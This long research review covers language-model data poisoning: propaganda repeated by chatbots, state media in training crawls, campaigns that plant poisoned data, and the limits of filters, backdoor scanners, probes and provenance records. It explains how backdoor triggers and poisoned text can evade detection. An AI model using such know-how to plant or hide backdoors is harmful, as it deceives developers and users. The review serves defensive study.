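In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, reported a far higher rate than any of these. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and have little or no mainstream coverage. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims, and about 70% of those answers repeated the claim.

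But GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included a warning. For example, when asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Claude's result could therefore be reported as 70% if every repeated claim counts, or 20% if only claims presented as true count.

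The think tank Demos studied claims from another Russian organisation under EU sanctions, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It collected 3,000 answers from five models, and about one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

| Test | Questions | What counted | Rate |
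|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Pravda claims, including requests for propaganda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims and widely debunked stories | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Pravda claims | Repeating the claim or not responding | 24% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Recent pro-Kremlin claims, typical users only | Repeating the claim | 15% |
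| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | Supporting or amplifying the claim | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | about 70% |

The choice of questions probably matters most. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, some designed to get around safety filters, and for not publishing the full set. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that its three kinds of prompt aim to reflect the full range of real users, including propagandists. That is a fair reason to test all three, but a third of the prompts imitate propagandists, who presumably make up a much smaller share of real users. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary person gets a false answer.

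Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately.

Live search adds more variation, because search results change from day to day and chatbots don't always search. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia had taken the village. Citations also don't reliably show what a chatbot read. Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so GDI had to look for sources named in the text of the answers.

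GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. Sites on the list had appeared in the results for 30 of 34 questions, and blocking reduced this to one. But Claude agreed with the claim about as often as before, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers, perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### How to tell training from retrieval

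None of these audits isolated the effect of training. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, according to their *Additional methodological details appendix*. The later audits asked about very recent claims. NewsGuard's test of Claude, for example, used claims that spread between January and April 2026. A model released before a claim existed can't have learned it in training, so those answers almost certainly came from retrieval.

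A better test would be to turn web search off and ask the model about false claims that spread well before its training data ended. Researchers could also ask the same questions to an older version whose data ended before the claims appeared. If only the newer version repeated the claims, it would probably have learned them in training. It might still have learned them from a newspaper that quoted them, so the questions would need to cover invented details that appeared only on the planted pages. The most convincing test would be to train the same model with and without those pages, which only the developer could do.

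The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked directly for propaganda in training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The lab suspects that Common Crawl's crawler had begun to give the site higher priority. Links from elsewhere may have helped, since the crawler prioritizes well-connected sites. CheckFirst had found more than 1,900 links on Wikipedia to Pravda sites, and ISD's *Link by link* found hundreds of other web pages that cite the network.

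Most of those 40,000 pages would probably not reach a model. Olmo 3's filters and removal of duplicates kept about 4% of the documents in its starting collection, and at that rate about 1,600 of the Pravda pages would survive. Comparing that number with the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to create a backdoor would be misleading, because those documents all taught one behaviour with one trigger, while the Pravda articles make many different claims.

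In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports a much larger count, nearly 2 million documents from Pravda-related domains in Common Crawl's 2024 data, but his figures start in 2013, ten years before CheckFirst's. "Pravda" means "truth" and is a common newspaper name, so his list may include unrelated sites. He classed only about 2.7% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. He also found about 22,000 documents from these domains in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, which suggests that quality filters don't exclude such sites.

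DFRLab tested whether a model had learned such text by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and letting it continue. The model hadn't been through post-training, so it just predicted the next words. It reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The model couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

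So Russian state propaganda was very probably in the training data of a widely used model. But RT wrote the article for human readers, and a model that can recite it may still call the claim false when asked. DFRLab didn't test that, and it couldn't test the Pravda network this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training removed most of a planted brand preference, so DFRLab's claim that learned propaganda can be removed only by retraining the model from scratch seems too strong. However, nobody has shown that post-training works as well on political claims.

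### State media and commercial models

The best evidence that state-controlled text on the web affects commercial models through training comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Substantial stretches of the same wording appeared in 3.1 million CulturaX documents. That was 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

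Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese news site would have kept most of the copied text.

The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases in ordinary Chinese web text, which suggests that the models had trained on the material.

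To test its effect, the researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, another open model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. State-controlled but unscripted news on the same topics had a smaller effect, and random Chinese web text had the smallest.

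Commercial models behaved as this experiment would predict. Research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions about Chinese politics, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 other countries, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

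Some of this could have other causes, since people writing in Chinese may be more positive about China even when the state hasn't influenced them. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this by retraining GPT-3.5 without state media. But the separate results are consistent with each other and seem to hold for newer models. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on 2026 models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

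The Chinese state wrote the articles to influence Chinese readers, so this isn't a confirmed case of data poisoning. Waight and colleagues call the effect on models "indirect and unintentional" so far. But the case suggests what deliberate poisoning might require. The state supplied millions of documents with consistent wording, on subjects where it could also censor opposing views. The Pravda network publishes enough material, but it doesn't control what other people publish in English or French.

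### People who say they are poisoning AI

Some people openly and deliberately supply poisoned data. Nightshade, a tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes barely visible changes to pictures. An image generator that trains on enough altered pictures of dogs may start drawing cats when someone asks for dogs. Its makers describe Nightshade as "a last defense for content creators" against companies that ignore requests not to copy their work.

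In experiments by the makers of Nightshade, fewer than 100 pictures altered with the tool could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt. Nobody seems to have shown such an effect in a commercial image generator. In 2025, other researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects nearly all Nightshade pictures and can undo much of the change. Artists who rely on Nightshade may therefore have less protection than they think.

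Other people build traps for crawlers. Nepenthes, which an anonymous programmer released in January 2025, generates an endless maze of pages that link to one another. It mainly wastes crawlers' time, but a site owner can also fill the pages with nonsense in the hope of damaging models. Cloudflare, a website security company, offers a similar maze but fills it with accurate scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so it isn't data poisoning.

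The nonsense is also the kind of text that curation pipelines remove best, and there seems to be no published measurement of its effect on a trained model. A trap can also catch an ordinary search engine's crawler and make the site drop out of search results.

Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers, mostly computer code with subtle errors. Its makers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, they work in the AI industry, and the one who contacted the publication was employed by a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous.

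The campaign was inspired by Souly and colleagues' finding that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. The Register describes this as showing that a few documents can degrade a model's quality, but the finding was about backdoors. Faulty code without a trigger is an attempt at general damage, which depends much more than a backdoor does on the poison's share of the data. A few hundred bad files among billions of documents would probably have no noticeable effect.

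In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, a commenter objected that much of AI's recent progress came from reinforcement learning and from changes in how finished models run, which poisoned pages wouldn't affect. This is partly right. Faulty programs fail when run, so reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions should correct some bad coding habits. But this training starts from a pretrained model, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived a short round of reinforcement learning.

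These projects are good evidence that some people, including people who know how developers build models, will supply poisoned data if a tool makes it easy. They don't show that the poisoning works at scale. Their makers have a reason to publicise any success, but no one has published a test in which Poison Fountain's data made a commercial model worse.

### Why closed training data leaves the question open

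No case made public by early December 2026 seems to meet the standard of proof, and AI developers' public statements haven't provided one either. After the Demos study, OpenAI said it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, and Mistral said it takes disinformation extremely seriously. Neither company said whether planted pages had affected its models through training.

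An outsider who suspects poisoning can't search a company's training data for the planted page. Common Crawl is public, but a page's presence there doesn't mean a particular company kept it, as the missing Reliable Russian News articles suggest. If a chatbot repeats a planted claim with search turned off, that is better evidence, but the outsider still can't check where the model got it.

A company would also struggle to prove that its model hadn't been poisoned. It could search its data for pages from the Pravda sites, but copies on other sites would be easy to miss. It could test the model on known false claims, but it wouldn't know what trigger a backdoor used. And if it found a successful attack, publishing the details could embarrass it and help other attackers, so we can infer little from developers' silence.

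Open models are the best ones to study because anyone can examine both the training data and the finished model. Olmo 3 is too early to test the effect of the Pravda network's growth, since its web data ends in 2024, when Common Crawl had barely begun to archive the network's English site. With an equally open model trained on web data from 2025 and 2026, researchers could find every Pravda page that passed the filters, then turn search off and ask the model about the claims on those pages.

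## How well filters and scans find poisoned data

A developer can check for poison on the hub where a dataset is published, in the curation pipeline, and in the finished model. Hub scans take few resources, but they check for malicious code rather than poisoned data. Scans of finished models check for backdoors, but researchers have tested them mostly on models they had poisoned very heavily.

### Scans of uploaded files

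Hugging Face runs every file in a repository through the antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Cisco provides an updated version of ClamAV with detection designed for AI files. Hugging Face also scans pickle files, which are a common format for models and can run code on the computer that loads them. This scan lists the functions that a file imports and highlights suspicious ones, though Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that it isn't foolproof. The site also shows results from other companies' scanners, including one from VirusTotal (2025) that covers datasets as well as models.

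The most recent large test covered model files, not datasets. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built ModelShield, a scanner that loads each model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41, and three other existing scanners caught 29%, 80% and 93%. One of the malicious models, which gave an attacker remote control of the computer, had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

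These percentages count only malicious models that ModelShield could detect. On a separate set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious files, mostly because their code did nothing harmful while being monitored. PickleScan missed only 5 malicious files but wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones.

A warning doesn't necessarily stop people from using a file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found that 22% of the models were each mentioned in at least one project. Some developers may have had good reason to ignore the warning, since Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a model file isn't always malicious.

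None of these scans checks whether a dataset's labels or claims are true. The invented file of nurses' answers would pass because it is plain text and contains no program. The "ok" badge beside it would mean only that the file probably won't infect a developer's computer.

### Why ordinary text filters miss poison

The filters in a curation pipeline analyze the text, but they are designed to remove junk. A quality classifier could easily score a clear explanation with one false claim above a rambling but accurate blog post.

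Duplicate removal rarely catches documents that make the same claim in different words, because they share no long passages and their hashes differ. A developer could try to remove documents with the same meaning, but that would also remove thousands of legitimate pages that repeat one another's claims.

These filters are probably most useful against poison that looks like a mistake, such as the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. But the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary technical writing. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were also fluent and might pass even if a developer filtered comments separately from the page.

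### Filtering out a known topic

Filters can work well when the developer knows what to look for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their experiment is a good test of whether a developer can remove a particular kind of document from a pretraining set, although the documents weren't poison.

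The researchers started with a collection of scientific papers on the topic. A language model read about 15,000 of them and picked out 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. A program then flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. In the stricter version, the researchers deleted every flagged document. In the milder version, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selected which flagged documents to delete.

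The word list caught 98% of the on-topic documents among labelled test documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the topic, depending on the test set. In the pretraining data, it flagged 8.4% of about 410 million documents, or roughly 35 million.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested each model on the hazardous biology with four-choice questions, counting the answer to which it gave the highest probability. The model trained without filtering was right 36% of the time, and the one trained with strict filtering 24%, about as often as guessing. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%. Even the most computationally intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

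O'Brien and colleagues could filter out the text they wanted to remove largely because they had thousands of examples of it and its vocabulary was distinctive. A developer looking for an unknown trigger has no examples, and the trigger may not even be a word. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes earlier attacks triggered by a writing style or sentence structure. Searching for the planted behaviour instead may also fail, since Bouaziz and colleagues planted a behaviour using poison that contained no examples of it.

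Topic filters also don't distinguish true claims from false ones. O'Brien and colleagues could delete accurate and inaccurate biology alike because they wanted to keep both out of the model. A developer building a medical chatbot can't delete everything about drugs. She could use a similar filter to find the pages about drugs and hold them to a higher standard, but she would still need a way to tell which claims are true.

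### What happens when poison is very rare

Suppose that somebody builds a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. This would be a remarkably good filter. The developer runs it on one billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned:

poisoned documents flagged = 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248

clean documents flagged = 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

share of flagged documents that are poisoned ≈ 248 ÷ 1,000,248 ≈ 0.025%

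About one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. The filter very rarely flags clean text, but there are four million clean documents for every poisoned one.

If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, she loses a million clean documents, which is only 0.1% of her data and far less than ordinary filtering removes. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Deletion would be a good defence if the clean documents it removes are spread fairly evenly across subjects and dialects. If they are mostly about one subject or in one dialect, deletion could remove a large part of what the model would have learned about it.

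Human review is much less practical. At one minute per document, reading everything the filter flagged would take about nine years of full-time work, and a reviewer would spend roughly 67 hours on clean text for each poisoned document. The filter's false alarm rate matters enormously here:

| Clean text wrongly flagged | Clean documents flagged | Documents read per poisoned one | Full-time work for one reviewer |
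|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 40,000 | 93 years |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 4,000 | 9 years |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 400 | 11 months |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 40 | 1 month |

Reading a sample of the flagged documents wouldn't help much. Someone who read 1,000 of the million would have only about a one in five chance of seeing any poison, and might reasonably conclude that the filter was broken. A reviewer who did find a poisoned document might mistake it for a legitimate one. A developer who relies on deleting flagged documents may therefore never learn that anyone attacked her.

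Achieving the 99% is also the hardest part. Nobody can measure how well a filter catches poison that nobody has seen, and an attacker can test documents on any published filter.

### Looking for unusual or influential examples

Reviewers' work would be easier if software grouped suspicious documents that have something in common. One approach is to run each training example through a model and record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. Examples that share a trigger may produce similar activations and form a separate cluster.

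This should work better on a small post-training dataset, where 2% of the examples might be poisoned, than on a web crawl, where 250 poisoned documents could easily go unnoticed among thousands of harmless clusters. Even on small datasets, automatic screening can fail, as it did with Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agent traces.

Triggers leave traces inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' activations down into separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and could choose the features by comparing prompts with and without it, which a developer facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

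Without that knowledge, the traces can even be misleading. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A detector that looked for signs of a harmful request would probably let the triggered request through.

Influence methods start from a bad answer and work backwards. They estimate how much each training example contributed to the answer, in the simplest case with

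influence ≈ gradient for the training example · gradient for the bad answer

The dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding up the results. A large positive value means training on the example moved the model's parameters in a direction that made the answer more likely. Bouaziz and colleagues used nearly the same calculation in reverse to search for text that would teach a secret response. So an influence method could in principle find their poison, even though a text search couldn't.

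However, the developer needs to have seen the bad answer, so these methods are better for investigating an attack than for discovering one. They also require a lot of computation, since computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as training on them all once. And if a model learned a false claim from thousands of comments, each comment may have had too little influence to stand out.

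### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Microsoft researchers have tried to find triggers without searching the training data at all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with backdoors often recite the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text, some of which may be memorised training data.
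2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each string in front of some ordinary questions and scores how much the string behaves like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is roughly

score = *a* × attention to the string + *b* × randomness of the answer + *c* × likelihood of the normal answer

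where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the researchers chose. A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of the text when it processes another. In models with backdoors, the rest of the prompt tends to pay little attention to the trigger, the answer becomes more predictable, and the normal answer becomes unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also compared it with two other scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors:

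| Scanner | What it assumes | Gemma 3, 270 million | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The trigger is a fixed string | 83% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| BAIT | The backdoor gives a fixed answer | Not finished in 24 hours | 43% | 92% | 77% |
| ICLScan | The user knows the planted behaviour | 67% | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. This makes the search easier, though Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the training could make the backdoor more selective.

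The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, apart from some small changes to the weights. But they matched the final check to behaviours they already knew about, measuring repeated answers for one kind of backdoor and security flaws for the other. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run a separate check for each behaviour that worried them, and could miss one they hadn't thought of.

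Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 models would still have about a one in 18 chance of producing no false alarms. Hugging Face has more than two million models, so scanning them all with a false alarm rate of 1% would produce over 20,000 false alarms.

For web poisoning, the biggest limitation is that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning already trained models on datasets in which half the examples were poisoned. Poison from the web would be a tiny fraction of the training data. A model is much less likely to reproduce something so rare, and later training on clean conversations could make it less likely still. The scanner might work better on a model fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset from a hub, especially if the developer trained on it several times, but they didn't test lower poison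 rates.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to a theme, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed string. Only one of the 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. The test resembled the first step of Microsoft's scanner but used a simpler way of getting the model to write, and it didn't include the later steps. Still, if the memorised text hardly ever contains the trigger, those later steps have very little evidence from which to identify it.

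The scanner also needs the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner can't check a model available only through a company's online service, so users of most commercial chatbots have to rely on the company to run the scan. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Watching the model while people use it

A developer who can't find the trigger in advance could try to detect when an attacker uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work with linear probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's activations into a warning score. In test models with planted backdoors, the probes scored a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than an ordinary case more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though the examples used to build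 them contained no information about the trigger.

This is promising because the attacker has to supply the trigger for the backdoor to do any harm. But according to the same analysis, the signal may differ in other kinds of model, or in a backdoor designed to avoid a known probe. False alarms are also a problem here because the trigger would rarely appear. If a probe wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, a service with a million conversations a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily, perhaps for months before anyone used the trigger. The service could respond to each alarm automatically, for example by making an agent ask for permission before it runs a command. This would annoy some users but wouldn't require anyone to read the conversations.

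Probes and trigger scanners probably won't help find a planted preference for one brake cable over another, because there is no trigger to find and the model isn't switching to a different way of behaving. The developer would have to check the model's answers, as Alber and colleagues did with medical claims.

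## Provenance records, standards and legal duties

Filters and scans check the data or the model for signs of poison. A developer can also investigate a dataset's provenance, which covers where it came from, who has handled it and how they changed it. This information is hard to find for most public datasets.

### How well public datasets record their origins

The most thorough checks come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 post-training datasets back to their creators and compared the licence each creator had chosen with the one listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. A licence sets out how others may use the data, so it has no direct bearing on poisoning, but it is one of the easiest facts to copy between sites. If the licence gets lost, facts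 that are harder to copy, such as who wrote the answers, probably get lost too.

The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, though the information usually existed elsewhere. Of the 1,289 datasets with no licence listed on Hugging Face, the auditors found one for 894 by reading papers, code repositories and project pages.

The auditors also report that the sites were too permissive about licensing for 16% to 29% of the datasets. On Hugging Face it was 27%, or 505 datasets. For 217 of these, the site showed no licence, although the creator had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use. For another 164, the site listed a commercial licence where the auditors found none. Only 122, or under 7% of all the Hugging Face datasets audited, were labelled as free for commercial use against the creator's stated terms. Many of the mistakes seem honest, since contributors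 often assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data.

The Initiative later extended its audit to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets, checking the terms of the original sources as well as each dataset's licence. Only a quarter of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, by volume, carried a commercial restriction from at least one source, often because a company's model had written some of it. For synthetic datasets, the model was most often recorded as ChatGPT, with no version given. If one version of ChatGPT turned out to have a fault, a developer couldn't tell which of those datasets contained its output.

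Links between datasets are even harder to find. Schema.org has fields for declaring that a dataset is a copy of another or was derived from it, but Lin, Alrashed and Noy (2024), in *Relationships are Complicated! An Analysis of Relationships Between Datasets on the Web*, found neither field filled in for any pair of datasets in their random sample. They therefore trained a classifier to infer relationships from names and descriptions, then ran it on 2.7 million datasets. About 20% were related to at least one other dataset. Most of the relationships were copies, and only 1.8% were derivations.

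The figure for derivations is probably too low. In tests, this classifier found only a third of the derived datasets. It compared each dataset only with the 20 whose descriptions were most similar, so it could easily miss one that had been given a new name and description. Derivations are the most important links for poisoning because they let bad rows reach people who have never heard of the original dataset.

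Provenance records lose more detail when a dataset is used to train a model. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application using that model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. They could trace only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose publishers list their training data in the metadata. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

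### What a provenance record contains

The web standards body W3C defines provenance in *PROV-DM* as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data". Version 1.1 of the Croissant metadata format, which MLCommons announced in February 2026, uses W3C's provenance vocabulary. Publishers can state what a dataset was derived from, which process produced it and which person or program was responsible. They can attach these statements to the whole dataset, to one file or column, or to a single value. For example, they can record who wrote each label in a collection of pictures.

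Suppose a research group cleans the invented dataset of nurses' answers, and a software company then rewrites the cleaned version. Their records might look like this:

| Dataset | Derived from | Process | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Patient Questions, 40,000 answers | Questions to a hospital helpline | Nurses wrote the answers | Lakeford University Hospital |
| Clean Patient Questions, 36,000 answers | Everyday Patient Questions | A script removed duplicates and very short answers | A university research group |
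| Friendly Health Chat, 36,000 answers | Clean Patient Questions | A language model rewrote each answer in a warmer tone | A software company, using a named version of the model |

With these records, a developer who finds Friendly Health Chat can trace it back two steps to the hospital, rather than seeing only the software company's name, and can compare the versions if the earlier ones are still online.

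If the research group published the script and a hash of the file it started from, she can check the script's work completely by running it again, which should give exactly the same 36,000 answers. She can't repeat the rewriting exactly, because a language model may word an answer differently each time, but she could compare a sample of answers from before and after the rewriting. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a similar division for whole training pipelines, in which outsiders would check the repeatable steps by hash and signed statements would cover only the steps that nobody can repeat.

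None of this helps with the first row of the table. If the uploader invented the hospital's involvement and a supplement company wrote 300 of the answers, the research group and the software company could still describe their own work accurately, and the developer would trace their records back to the uploader's false one.

Publishers may also leave the provenance fields blank. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires basic facts such as a name, a description, a licence, a creator and a publication date, but only recommends provenance statements. Hashes are optional too, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with numbered versions. MLCommons advises publishers not to give a hash for a file they expect to keep updating, so the newest data in a dataset that grows every day would not be protected by a hash.

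MLCommons says that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, and the Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, says that more than 800,000 do on Hugging Face alone. A repository can generate basic Croissant metadata automatically from information it already holds, so these counts don't show how many publishers have filled in the provenance fields, and nobody seems to have published that number.

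Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. This should help developers who build on its archives, since they can link their datasets to the particular crawl they used. Most companies don't identify the crawl in their public summaries.

### Datasheets, business standards and signatures

A datasheet is an older kind of record, in which a dataset's creators answer set questions about why they made it, how they collected and processed the data, and who will maintain it. Written answers can include details that a form has no field for. The hospital might mention, for example, that its nurses answered questions at the end of night shifts. But somebody has to read the answers, and the Data Provenance Initiative's auditors point out that even good datasheets are hard to combine when a model trains on hundreds of datasets. Their tool instead produces "data provenance cards", which software can search,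 filter and combine, as it can with Croissant records.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for businesses that exchange data. They cover a dataset's source, its provenance (including where and how the data was generated) and its permitted use. A company buying data can refuse to pay a supplier who leaves out this information, but someone downloading a free file from Kaggle has no payment to withhold.

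Content credentials are digitally signed provenance records, used mainly for pictures, video and audio. They come from an industry coalition called C2PA. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, adds a note of what it did, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that neither the file nor the note has changed since. If a picture in a link dataset had credentials from a known photographer, an attacker who bought the expired domain that hosted it couldn't put the photographer's signature on a replacement.

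However, websites often strip this information when they resize a picture, and most older pictures never had it. A developer who accepted only signed pictures would probably lose most of a dataset like LAION-5B, much as one who required matching hashes would lose most of CC-3M.

### False records, honest signatures and anonymous text

Provenance records can be wrong because the people who write them can lie or make mistakes. Jewitt and Li's study gives the example of Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. Nobody had the right to grant that permission, but the label looked like any other, and several companies trained models on the books.

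Small errors can also go unnoticed. The first example in the Croissant specification labels two hashes as SHA-256, but each has 32 characters, and a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64. A program that checked the real files against these values would reject both. The mistake is easy to make in an illustration, but dataset publishers will presumably copy from the example.

Signatures would help developers catch some false records. If Lakeford University Hospital signed its datasets and published its key, the supplement company couldn't pass off its own file as the hospital's. Google Dataset Search has no comparable check. Even with one, the company could sign the file under its own name or that of a new, respectable-sounding institute. The signature would be genuine, and the developer would still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

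Even a trustworthy signer may unknowingly sign for poisoned data. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a company's training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The company's system signs the model as usual, so the signature is valid. With ordinary software, an outsider could rebuild the program from its source and see that the result didn't match. But training a model twice gives slightly different parameters even when nothing is wrong, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that such signing systems shift the problem of trust from the model to its signer.

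Provenance is harder to establish for text from the open web. A complete record for the comment about brake cables could include the page's address, the crawl date, the program that extracted the text and the filters it passed. The developer would then know how the comment was collected and processed, but not who wrote it or why. Requiring a verified author for every sentence would exclude most of the web, including nearly all useful writing published under pseudonyms.

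### Tracing, recall and selective trust

Supporters of provenance records can still argue that the records limit the damage once somebody discovers a problem. Fairly good evidence for this comes from a related problem, in which questions from a public test end up in training data and make a model's score on that test meaningless.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace the sources of 83 popular post-training datasets. The agents read each dataset's documentation, identified the datasets it drew on, and repeated the process for those. The resulting map had 430 datasets and 971 links between them, and people reviewed the links that the agents were least sure of. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained about 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. The questions came in through upstream datasets identified on the map; Caco-1.3M's makers hadn't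 added the test themselves.

Poisoned rows could spread the same way. They would be harder to find, because researchers can search for known test questions but have no list of poisoned rows. Once a developer found one, though, she could use such a map to see where it came from and who else had probably received it.

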